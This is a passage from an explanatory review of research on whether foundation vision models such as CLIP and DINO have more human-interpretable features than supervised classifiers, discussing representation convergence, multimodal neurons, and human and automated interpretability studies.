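Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models in this way. Models that handled more of the tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations, while the weak models differed from one another. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with vision models. CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, aligned especially well, but fine-tuning them on ImageNet classification reduced the alignment. This last result may be the most relevant to breadth, because training a broad model for a narrower task moved it away from the common representation.

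Of the explanations Huh and colleagues offer, the most relevant to broad training is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. A lesion classifier can use a shortcut that works only for its seven diagnoses. For this reason, they accept that special-purpose systems may never converge.

They also describe, for an idealised world, what models would converge to. Some kinds of self-supervised training push the product of two representations towards a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

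PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If beaks appear in 1% of scenes, feathers in 1%, and both in 0.8%, they occur together 80 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 80, or about 4.4. If pictures and text both recorded everything about the world, they would contain the same co-occurrences, and models of either would learn the same similarities. In a test of this idea with colour, co-occurrences of colours in photographs and of colour words in text both produce roughly the layout of colours that people perceive. But real pictures and text don't record everything, and some things, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to photograph.

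### How much do models really converge?

The alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Model size can also inflate similarity scores, so Gröger and colleagues (2026) calibrated the scores to correct for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size after the correction. The growth largely disappeared for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Bigger models therefore seem to be more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not much more alike in the overall layout.

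Some of the similarity between models doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had a CKA (a measure of representational similarity) of 0.612 after training and 0.864 with random weights. Training made them less alike, so the architecture must account for much of the similarity. The trained models also reasoned differently despite sharing representations of their inputs. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), alignment probably depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models, and researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

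These criticisms don't refute the idea that good models group similar things together, which is what the argument for readability most depends on. But they make it risky to treat a rising similarity score as a sign that models are approaching human concepts.

### Units that respond to an idea

Vivid examples of readable features in a broad model come from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match internet images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single units in CLIP's image network that respond to a person or an idea in several forms. One responds to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". For contrast, they show a unit in the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

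Training on captions favors such units. To match a photograph of a politician with its caption, a network has to identify the politician, and it can also use what people associate with them. All the CLIP models that Goh and colleagues examined had a unit for Donald Trump. The researchers sorted about 650 images by hand and found that more than 90% of the images that activated the unit most strongly were related to Trump. The unit also responds, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence.

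Of 50 units sampled from CLIP's last convolutional layer, 38 (76%) were judged interpretable, nine polysemantic with recognisable parts, and three uninterpretable so far. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable units could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The share also depends on how broad a description may count as one meaning. A judge who wanted a visual description would call the Spider-Man unit polysemantic. Without a figure for an ImageNet classifier under the same rule, the 76% doesn't establish that CLIP is more readable.

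The labels do have some predictive value. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Knowing this, the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. Because the label helps people predict this mistake, it is more useful than one that only fits the images that activate the unit most.

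Still, CLIP differs from a task-specific classifier in more than breadth, because it learned from descriptions that people wrote. An earlier version, trained to predict captions word by word, had similar features, but it also learned from human descriptions. Language may therefore explain why these features are readable. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports units that respond to particular image contents in a transformer pretrained only on text. Researchers could remove a concept from the model's image captions by changing the activity of these units. The clinic's encoder learned mainly from the images themselves, so the clinic can't assume that it has units like CLIP's.

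### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who contributed to both the CoinRun and the CLIP research, had earlier proposed a more general pattern. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes it as a curve in which readability falls, rises and falls again as models become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat more capable models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and easier to read, until the models reach roughly human performance. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

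Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier. Both learned to classify ImageNet, so the example is about capability and doesn't isolate the effect of broad training. It still complicates the comparison of the clinic's two systems, because the lesion network trained from scratch was the less accurate one. Its lower accuracy might make it simpler to explain, or, on Olah's account, the network may have learned confused concepts.

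In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah confirmed that the account was accurate and described the final decline in interpretability as gradual. He expected models to form useful abstractions that people could still learn, though with increasing effort, and said he had already learned a good deal from ImageNet models about telling dog breeds apart. A lesion encoder might have a feature for a real sign of melanoma that dermatologists have never named, and raters would probably mark that feature as uninterpretable.

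In a review of the post, Daniel Filan, who later wrote the CoinRun dissertation, objected that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring. He also thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak as long as nobody understood how the networks built their apparent concepts.

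### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can perform its task perfectly and still have disorganized internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture. Plotting a single unit's activation at every pixel shows everything that unit does.

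The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favourites from 15 variants at a time, without any fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered form. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull. The two networks' outputs look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and different units handle the skull's overall shape, its eyes and its mouth. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and changing a weight just distorts the picture.

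Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network has split one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, into disconnected pieces, and those pieces interfere with things that should be independent of them. To test whether the network had clean features along directions that don't match its units, the researchers looked at alternative directions and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The disorder remained, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

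Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but it got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, although correct answers don't prove that it uses a single mechanism for both. They also cite work on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which found that the network keeps track of the board with many narrow rules.

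Broad training might even encourage fracture. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may learn a makeshift way to do arithmetic in calculus problems before it learns a general one. The Picbreeder skull, by contrast, descended from images that were already symmetric. If the order of learning matters this much, fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on lesion images could produce a better organised classifier than training from scratch, because the encoder would already have learned some regularities.

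The skull networks are weak evidence against broad training, though. The disorganised one learned from a single image, which is about as narrow as training can get. The organised one probably got some of its structure from the visitors, who kept choosing images that appealed to them. Kumar and colleagues suggest a more relevant experiment, which is to train one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric. The diversity hypothesis suggests that it would, at least if the skulls varied enough. Kumar and colleagues think that it might, or that it might just become more fractured.

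Results from CoinRun hint that a network can contain both readable features and fractured concepts. To check their labels, Hilton's team edited the weights of a fully trained player to remove its saw feature. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other losses hardly changed, so the label was a good one. But when the team made the saws invisible to the original player, it lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the edited player must have had other ways of detecting saws. Someone who found the saw feature would understand what it stood for, but only part of how the network avoids saws.

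### From organised to readable

Even if broad models do place similar things close together, it doesn't follow that people can read their features. Distances and products between representations are unaffected by rotation, whereas the meaning of a unit is not. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For any two representations x and y,

(Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy

Rotating a representation keeps each image's neighbours and the alignment score the same, but it can turn units with one meaning each into units that mix several, as in the earlier 45-degree example. So two models could have perfectly aligned representations, and a person might be able to read the units of only one of them.

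After a rotation the clean directions still exist, and a researcher might recover them with a sparse autoencoder. Colour is a harder case. Suppose an encoder places six hues evenly around a circle, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and uses two units for the horizontal and vertical position. This arrangement puts similar hues next to each other, but no direction responds to only one hue. With red at the far right, the horizontal unit has the value 1 for red and 0.5 for both yellow and magenta, so its value doesn't distinguish yellow from magenta. A tilted direction can separate those two, but whichever hue activates a direction most, a neighbouring hue activates it at least half as much.

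CLIP may contain something of this sort. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model could often recognise their own photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They found no San Francisco unit, and the city didn't seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city" either. They supposed that CLIP stores the information as a direction or some more complicated shape. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* casts doubt on the assumption that everything a network represents splits into separate features. Researchers rely on that assumption when they judge a method by the percentage of its features that people can explain.

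Nearness also doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If either of two things can trigger a state, it is unclear whether the state represents one of them or "one or the other", and similarity scores can't settle this. Suppose the clinic's encoder places a new lesion next to twenty known melanomas. A doctor can look at those twenty photographs, which is already a useful form of explanation. But if they all show both irregular pigment and a ruler, the doctor still can't tell which of the two led the encoder to place them close together.

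## Which vision models do people find easier to interpret?

A person who understands what a feature stands for should be able to predict how it will respond to a picture they have never seen. Two large experiments used this test to compare foundation models with ImageNet classifiers. The first, in 2023, found almost no difference between them. The second, in 2026, found that people understood the classifiers' features better. Both tested only whether people understood what single features respond to, not how the networks combine them.

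### A choice between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk on units from nine networks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one unit and nine that activated it least. The participant also saw two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that belonged with the strongly activating set.

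Suppose that set showed bicycles, clocks and coins, and the other set showed fields and beaches. Someone who concluded that the unit responds to round things would pick a new picture of a plate over one of a forest. Participants did not have to put the answer into words, and random guessing would be right half the time.

The team randomly picked 84 units from each network, spread over its layers, and had 30 people judge each unit. In total, the experiment tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed the checks for careless answers. A second version of the task replaced the example photographs with computer-generated images designed to activate the unit. People did worse with these images for every network tested, so photographs give the more favourable estimate of how well people can understand the units.

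Two pairs of networks come close to a fair test of pretraining because the networks in each pair share an architecture. One pair uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other uses ViT-B, a transformer. In each pair, one network learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and the other, a CLIP model, from 400 million captioned images.

With photographs, all nine networks scored about 80%. The later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), quotes 83% for the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 and 80% for the ImageNet version of ViT-B. The CLIP versions scored about the same. Zimmermann's team had decided that a gap between two models would matter in practice only if it reached 10 percentage points, and they found none that large. They chose the number of units to detect a gap of that size, so they could easily have missed a difference of a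 few points.

If there is a small effect, its direction may differ between the two architectures. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an image-similarity program, whose ranking seems to put the CLIP version slightly ahead for ResNet-50 but behind for ViT-B.

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, scored highest. It was the oldest and smallest of the nine networks, with 6.8 million parameters compared with 89 million for the largest. Neither a network's accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, nor the similarity of its decisions to people's predicted how well participants understood its units from photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that scale might help, because larger networks have more room for separate features and networks trained on more data make more human-like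 decisions. The results don't fit the rising part of Olah's curve, where more capable classifiers have crisper concepts, unless these networks were already past the peak.

### Harder trials and later layers

A score of 80% exaggerates how well people understood the units, because the strongly activating images in these trials came from roughly the top 200 for each unit, out of about 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. The team therefore ran harder trials with ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. The example images were as extreme as before, but the two new images came from less extreme parts of the unit's range. At the first step, the more active image was at the 99th percentile, so about 12,800 images still activated the unit more strongly.

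Scores for both networks dropped sharply at that first step and fell further when the new images came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. With computer-generated examples, people did little better than guessing. The units people understood best in the easy trials weren't reliably the ones they still understood in the harder trials.

The team found no sign in the distribution of activations that images which moderately activate a unit reflect a different behaviour, one the examples never showed. The distribution had a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster at the top. People had apparently learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but not much about the rest of its range. For the clinic, this would mean that a label such as "hair" might be right for the twenty photographs that activate the unit most, but a poor guide to an ordinary one.

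The one sign that large-scale pretraining mattered was in how scores varied with depth. Zimmermann and colleagues correlated the average score of each layer with its position in the network:

| Architecture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on 400 million captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Only the two correlations for the CLIP versions were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that large-scale pretraining may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. A rank correlation alone can't show this, because it compares layers only with other layers of the same network. But the two versions of each architecture had similar average scores, so a version whose scores rise more from early to late layers probably starts lower and ends higher.

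The diversity hypothesis could explain the gain in late layers, since captioned web images cover more kinds of objects and ideas than ImageNet. But it doesn't explain why early layers would get worse, because web images presumably contain edges and colours at least as varied as ImageNet's.

### Right answers without understanding

Colin and colleagues argue that participants could get trials right without understanding the unit. In one example, the weakly activating images show corn. If one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can rule it out and pick the other.

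To find out how much this matters, the researchers repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 (a ViT-B that divides images into patches 32 pixels wide), replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the exact middle of each unit's ranking. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 53% on ViT-B/32.

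The researchers subtract these baselines from the original scores, which reverses the ranking of the two networks. But subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. ResNet-50 also had less room for improvement, because its participants started at 60%. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible makes the two networks equal:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with informative examples | 83% | 80% |
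| Score with uninformative examples | 60% | 53% |
| Gain from the examples | 23 points | 27 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The control experiment therefore suggests that a three-point difference in the original scores is very weak evidence, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network. The researchers ran the control on only two of the nine networks, neither of them a CLIP model, so we don't know how much of the CLIP versions' scores came from elimination. If the CLIP versions' baselines differed from those of the ImageNet versions by seven points, as ResNet-50's did from ViT-B/32's, there could be a real difference in either direction within each pair despite the nearly tied scores.

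Comparing single units can also hide differences between models. Colin and colleagues found in earlier work on convolutional networks that this happens because superposition mixes features to a different degree in each model. For example, a network whose features are easy to interpret but spread across many units would score poorly.

### Pointing and naming

Their own experiment therefore used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers. Two of these, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from human labels. The other four were foundation models of the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

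For each model, the researchers trained an SAE on its last internal representation, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest directions for each input and set the rest to zero, which replaces the penalty α‖c‖₁ in the simpler version. Each dictionary had ten times as many directions as the representation had dimensions, which gave 7,680 directions for the larger models and 3,840 for ViT-S.

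The researchers fitted a linear probe for ImageNet classification on each model and used one shared set of images to find the features that contributed most to the probe's answers. They chose features this way because a random selection might have paired an important feature of one model with a trivial feature of another. They could then compare, for instance, the feature that mattered most in each model for recognizing a traffic light. They left out features that are active on most images, and ended up with between 545 and 1,305 features per model.

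For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with a heatmap for each photograph. A program produces each heatmap by repeatedly hiding random parts of the photograph and recording how the feature's activation changes. In one task, participants looked at a new image and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call success at the first task localizability and success at the second nameability, or semanticity.

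About 440 native English speakers took part, and the analysis uses some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks, which is only one or two responses per feature. A pilot had suggested that testing many features briefly gives a more reliable average for a model than testing a few thoroughly. The results are therefore much better evidence about models than about any particular feature.

### How the researchers scored a click

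Heatmaps differ in shape. Some have one small hot spot, while others are warm nearly everywhere, which makes it easy to hit a warm pixel by luck. The scoring rule tries to correct for this. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

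A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1.

Suppose a feature is active on a bird's beak and 80% of the image's pixels have below-average activation, so m is 0.8. A participant who clicks near the beak, on a pixel with higher activation than 95% of the image, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875. One who clicks on the bird's back, at the 60th percentile, scores 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. If the feature were instead spread across the bird and its surroundings, with half the pixels below average, clicks at the same two percentiles would score 0.95 and 0.6.

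Random clicks are equally likely to land at any percentile, so they score 0.75 − 0.5m on average. That is only 0.35 for the beak, but 0.5 for the spread-out feature, which matches what the researchers call the chance level. The rule therefore penalizes features with small hot spots somewhat more. This probably doesn't explain the study's main result, because the models with the most concentrated features still scored best.

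To score a description, the researchers cropped each of the nine photographs around the point where the feature was most active, then used CLIP to measure how well the description matched the crops. Scores in practice ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. A description paired with crops from a different feature scores about 0.19 on average.

### How large is the gap?

The table gives the median localizability and nameability for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

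| Model | Training | Localizability | Nameability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Human labels | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Human labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. The evidence is strong for the supervised ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models and scored 6 to 15 points higher on localizability. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

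ViT-S scored within a point of DINOv3 and CLIP, the two best foundation models, on localizability. The gap between the two supervised models was much larger, and the other supervised model did clearly better than all the foundation models.

Both supervised models scored higher on nameability than the foundation models. Because the scale is narrow, each model's distance above the 0.19 baseline is more informative than the small raw differences. ViT-B was 0.083 above it, CLIP 0.076 and SigLIP 0.063. Relative to that baseline, people's descriptions of the foundation models' features matched the images 8% to 24% less well than their descriptions of ViT-B's features.

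Scoring the descriptions with CLIP could be unfair because CLIP is also one of the models being compared, so the researchers rescored every description with six other image-and-text models. With all six, the supervised ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last among the five models of that size, even when SigLIP was the scorer. The order of the other three varied more. CLIP usually scored about the same as or higher than the two DINO models, but it scored far lower than both when BLIP was the scorer. The supervised model's advantage in nameability seems solid, but CLIP's lead over DINOv3 may result from the choice of scorer.

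The study found that people's confidence was a poor guide to the differences between models. People were most confident with DINOv2, although it ranked last on localizability and second to last on nameability. In the earlier experiment, however, people who felt surer about a photograph trial were more often right for almost every network. Confidence may therefore help to separate easy features from hard ones within a model but still mislead someone choosing between two models.

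### Is readability unrelated to capability?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues also compared the models' interpretability with their performance on three tasks: naming the object in an ImageNet photograph, labelling every region of a scene, and judging which parts of an image belong to the same object. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

| Task | Correlation with localizability | Correlation with nameability |
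|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| Labelling regions | −0.54 | −0.77 |
| Grouping parts | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The researchers read this as evidence that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlation of −0.77 for labelling regions just missed this threshold (p = 0.07). By a standard approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.97 to 0.1, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to interpret.

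Their own explanation for the gap fits the second possibility better. They suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. This resembles the far end of Olah's curve. But if such features were the main cause, we would expect readability to fall as performance rises, and they report finding no such trade-off.

The foundation models were less readable than the supervised models even though, as a group, they were better at naming objects in ImageNet photographs. This makes it hard to argue that they were less readable because they had learned less. DINOv2 and SigLIP also matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but scored about 8 points lower on localizability, so accuracy can't fully explain the differences in readability.

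### Features with a place in the picture

The best predictor of interpretability was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with a formula by Hoyer:

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here x is the list of the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only one pixel in a four-pixel heatmap is active, the ratio ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is 1 and H is (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1. If all four are equally active, the ratio is 2 and H is 0. If two are equally active, H is about 0.59, whether they are neighbours or at opposite corners.

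Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with nameability. The first correlation isn't very surprising, because people can only point to a feature that has a location. The second may arise because people find it easier to describe a feature when they can see which part of the picture it belongs to. Cropping the photographs could also favour concentrated features, since it cuts away most of a spread-out one, but the ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers scored descriptions against whole images.

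Zimmermann and colleagues also expected people to do better with units whose activity peaks in one place, but in their 2023 experiment they found no reliable relationship in the convolutional networks they checked. Both results can be right, because the 2023 experiment compared individual units, while the later study compared averages for six models, which may differ in many other ways that correlate with locality. The later study also required people to point at something, which the 2023 experiment didn't.

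Colin and colleagues find DINOv3 encouraging because its training explicitly promotes local features. It scored 9 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, which measures how well people can say where a feature is. The gain suggests that developers might be able to deliberately train models to be easier to interpret. On nameability, which measures how well people can say what a feature is, DINOv3 was ahead by only 0.001.

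The correlation of 0.99 is also awkward for this account. With a correlation that high, ranking the models by locality gives almost the same order as ranking them by nameability, so CLIP's features must be at least about as local as DINOv3's, even though CLIP was trained without DINOv3's special objective.

### Agreement about broad categories

The other predictor was how well a model agrees with people about which things are broadly alike. Researchers measure this by showing people three images and asking which is the odd one out. A model's answer is the image whose representation is least similar to the other two. A coarse comparison is a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass, while a fine one might involve different species of butterfly.

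Models that agreed with people on coarse comparisons had more readable features. In THINGS, a collection of human judgements, this agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability and 0.85 with nameability. Agreement on fine comparisons didn't predict either measure, nor did attending to the same parts of an image as people do.

This bears on the argument that good models converge on a shared representation of the world. If readability depends mainly on the overall layout, then bigger models' growing agreement about close neighbours wouldn't make features easier to understand, and this part of the convergence argument would be much weaker.

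The evidence is weaker for coarse agreement than for locality. In a second collection of judgements, called Levels, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.60 and weren't significant. Colin and colleagues test about eleven properties of the models against two measures of interpretability. With 22 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance, and the p-values for THINGS, 0.04 and 0.03, were only just under it. They also acknowledge that locality and coarse agreement may be correlated across these six models, so it isn't possible to say which of them matters.

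### ImageNet at every step

The study tested the supervised models on ImageNet, the dataset they had learned to classify. ImageNet supplied the images for training the SAEs, the task for choosing the important features, and the pictures that participants saw.

Two of the study's choices may have made the classifiers easier to interpret. First, the researchers examined the last representation before the output, where a classifier needs features that separate its categories, such as turtles from traffic lights. People invented these categories and have names for them. A foundation model's last representation has to serve other purposes too, such as matching a caption that mentions the weather. Second, the researchers used a dictionary of 7,680 directions, which may be large enough for a network organised around ImageNet's categories but too small for one that encodes many more features. If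 it is too small, some of its directions would blend several features.

But ImageNet may also have made the foundation models seem more interpretable than they are. For example, one of CLIP's features might respond to both turtles and a certain style of logo. If ImageNet contains turtles but few such logos, the feature would seem to participants to respond only to turtles. Repeating the experiment with a broader collection of images could therefore widen or narrow the gap.

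The choice of layer makes the two experiments hard to reconcile. The 2023 results suggested that large-scale pretraining makes late layers easier to interpret, so CLIP should have done well in a test of the last layer, but it scored 6 points below ViT-B on localizability. The studies also differ in whether they tested units or SAE features, and nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time. A next step would be to run the pointing task on early, middle and late layers of the same models.

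It is also unclear how narrowly the supervised models were trained. Colin and colleagues say only that the weights came from timm, a public library of vision models. Timm offers some versions of these networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and others trained first on a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. If the study used the latter, its "supervised" models were also broadly pretrained, and the study compares two kinds of pretraining.

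Even with the narrower weights, the two groups differ in more than breadth, because none of the four foundation models learned mainly from category labels. Labels might make features readable whether the training data are broad or narrow. The researchers argue that foundation-style pretraining must be responsible for the gap, since it appears both in models that learned from images alone and in models that learned from images and text, but neither kind learned mainly from labels.

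Two more kinds of network would help separate these explanations. One would be trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, as the original DINO was, and the other would be trained with category labels on a much broader collection. If the label-free ImageNet network were as hard to interpret as DINOv2, the lack of labels would be the more likely cause. If it were as easy to interpret as ViT-B, the more likely cause would be the breadth of DINOv2's training data.

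The lesion classifier differs from both groups. Like ViT-B, it learned from labels, but it had only seven of them and about 10,000 photographs. Training on a label such as "melanoma" doesn't require a network to represent pigment, borders or hair separately, so the classifier's features might be less readable than those of any model in these experiments. The experiments also tested members of the public on everyday pictures. A dermatologist might recognise a feature that those participants would call a brown smudge, or see that a feature they confidently called "a mole" mixes up two different diseases. The clinic would need to run the pointing and naming tasks on lesion photographs, with dermatologists as the participants, to find out which of its two systems is easier to interpret.

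## Do automated measures of vision models agree with the human studies?

The 2023 experiment with human participants cost at least $12,000 for nine networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimate that testing every unit of 835 networks in the same way would cost more than $1 billion. Researchers have therefore written programs to score interpretability automatically. One program's scores closely match the 2023 participants' results. Others give high scores for different properties, and some of them score pretrained or more accurate networks higher, although the human studies found no such advantage.

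### Matching units to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed an early measure in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark which pixels show the concept.

To test a unit, a program finds the places in the images where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares those places with the places that show each concept, using a ratio called intersection over union:

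IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a unit's most active regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two overlap on 400 pixels. The IoU is then 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. The team counted a unit as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04, so this unit would be a dog detector. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

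The threshold is lenient. If the unit's active region and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. They also asked people whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the program's labels for units with a clear meaning and 91% of the labels other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect.

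Bau and colleagues then compared networks that shared the AlexNet architecture but were trained differently. Some were trained on human labels to name objects or scenes. Others were self-supervised, trained on tasks such as adding colour to black-and-white photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles made from images. A network trained to name scenes had the most detectors. The self-supervised networks had many detectors for textures but few for objects.

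This agrees with the 2026 human study, in which people did best with a model trained on human labels. It also supports the suspicion that labels matter more than breadth, since these small self-supervised networks were very different from today's foundation models. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) trained a small network from scratch on captioned images in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The network developed many object detectors, so ordinary human descriptions may have much the same effect as category labels.

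But the measure favours this outcome. A unit is counted only if it matches an entry on Broden's list of English category words, which are much like the labels the supervised networks learned. A self-supervised unit that responds to a clear pattern with no common name is not counted.

The ranking of architectures only partly fits other evidence. AlexNet came last, which agrees with Olah's view that InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) is easier to interpret than AlexNet. But GoogLeNet, which came first in the 2023 human study, had fewer detectors than the larger VGG and ResNet networks. Counting concepts favours layers with more units, and when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG came first instead of ResNet.

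### Rotating a real network

A rotation preserves the distances between representations but can change what individual units detect. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each of the layer's 256 new units was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

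The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by Qᵀ. To check that a network can also learn to use the rotated units directly, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The loss of detectors contradicts an earlier claim that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Training had aligned many concepts with single units, although the task didn't require it.

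Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect to rotation. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to speed up training, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% instead of 50.0%) but greatly reduced the number of detectors. The researchers suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Such a choice could decide a comparison between a foundation model and a task-specific network, even though it is unrelated to the breadth of their data.

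### Starting from pretrained weights

Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, came closer to a fair test of pretraining. They trained two copies of ResNet-18 to recognise the 80 categories of object in MS COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The two reached similar accuracy, but the researchers' program found 219 concepts in the pretrained network and 150 in the other.

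The program, LaViSE, chooses from a vocabulary of 400,000 words instead of a fixed list like Broden's. It learns to translate a network's activations into word vectors, which place words with related meanings close together, and then picks the nearest words. It doesn't produce plausible words for every network. When it could give five words for each filter (another name for a channel), it recovered 22.6% of the matching concepts in a trained network but only 0.9% in an untrained one.

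Still, the pretrained network's extra concepts don't show that its filters are easier to understand. To describe one filter, LaViSE also uses the other filters in the layer, giving more weight to those that are active in the same places. Yang and colleagues did this because using a filter's own activity alone gave very poor descriptions. A layer that encodes more about a scene can therefore produce more words even if each filter is no easier to understand. The pretrained network would be expected to encode more, because it learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories as well as COCO's 80. The result also comes from a single pair of networks, and ImageNet is narrow compared with the data used to train DINOv3.

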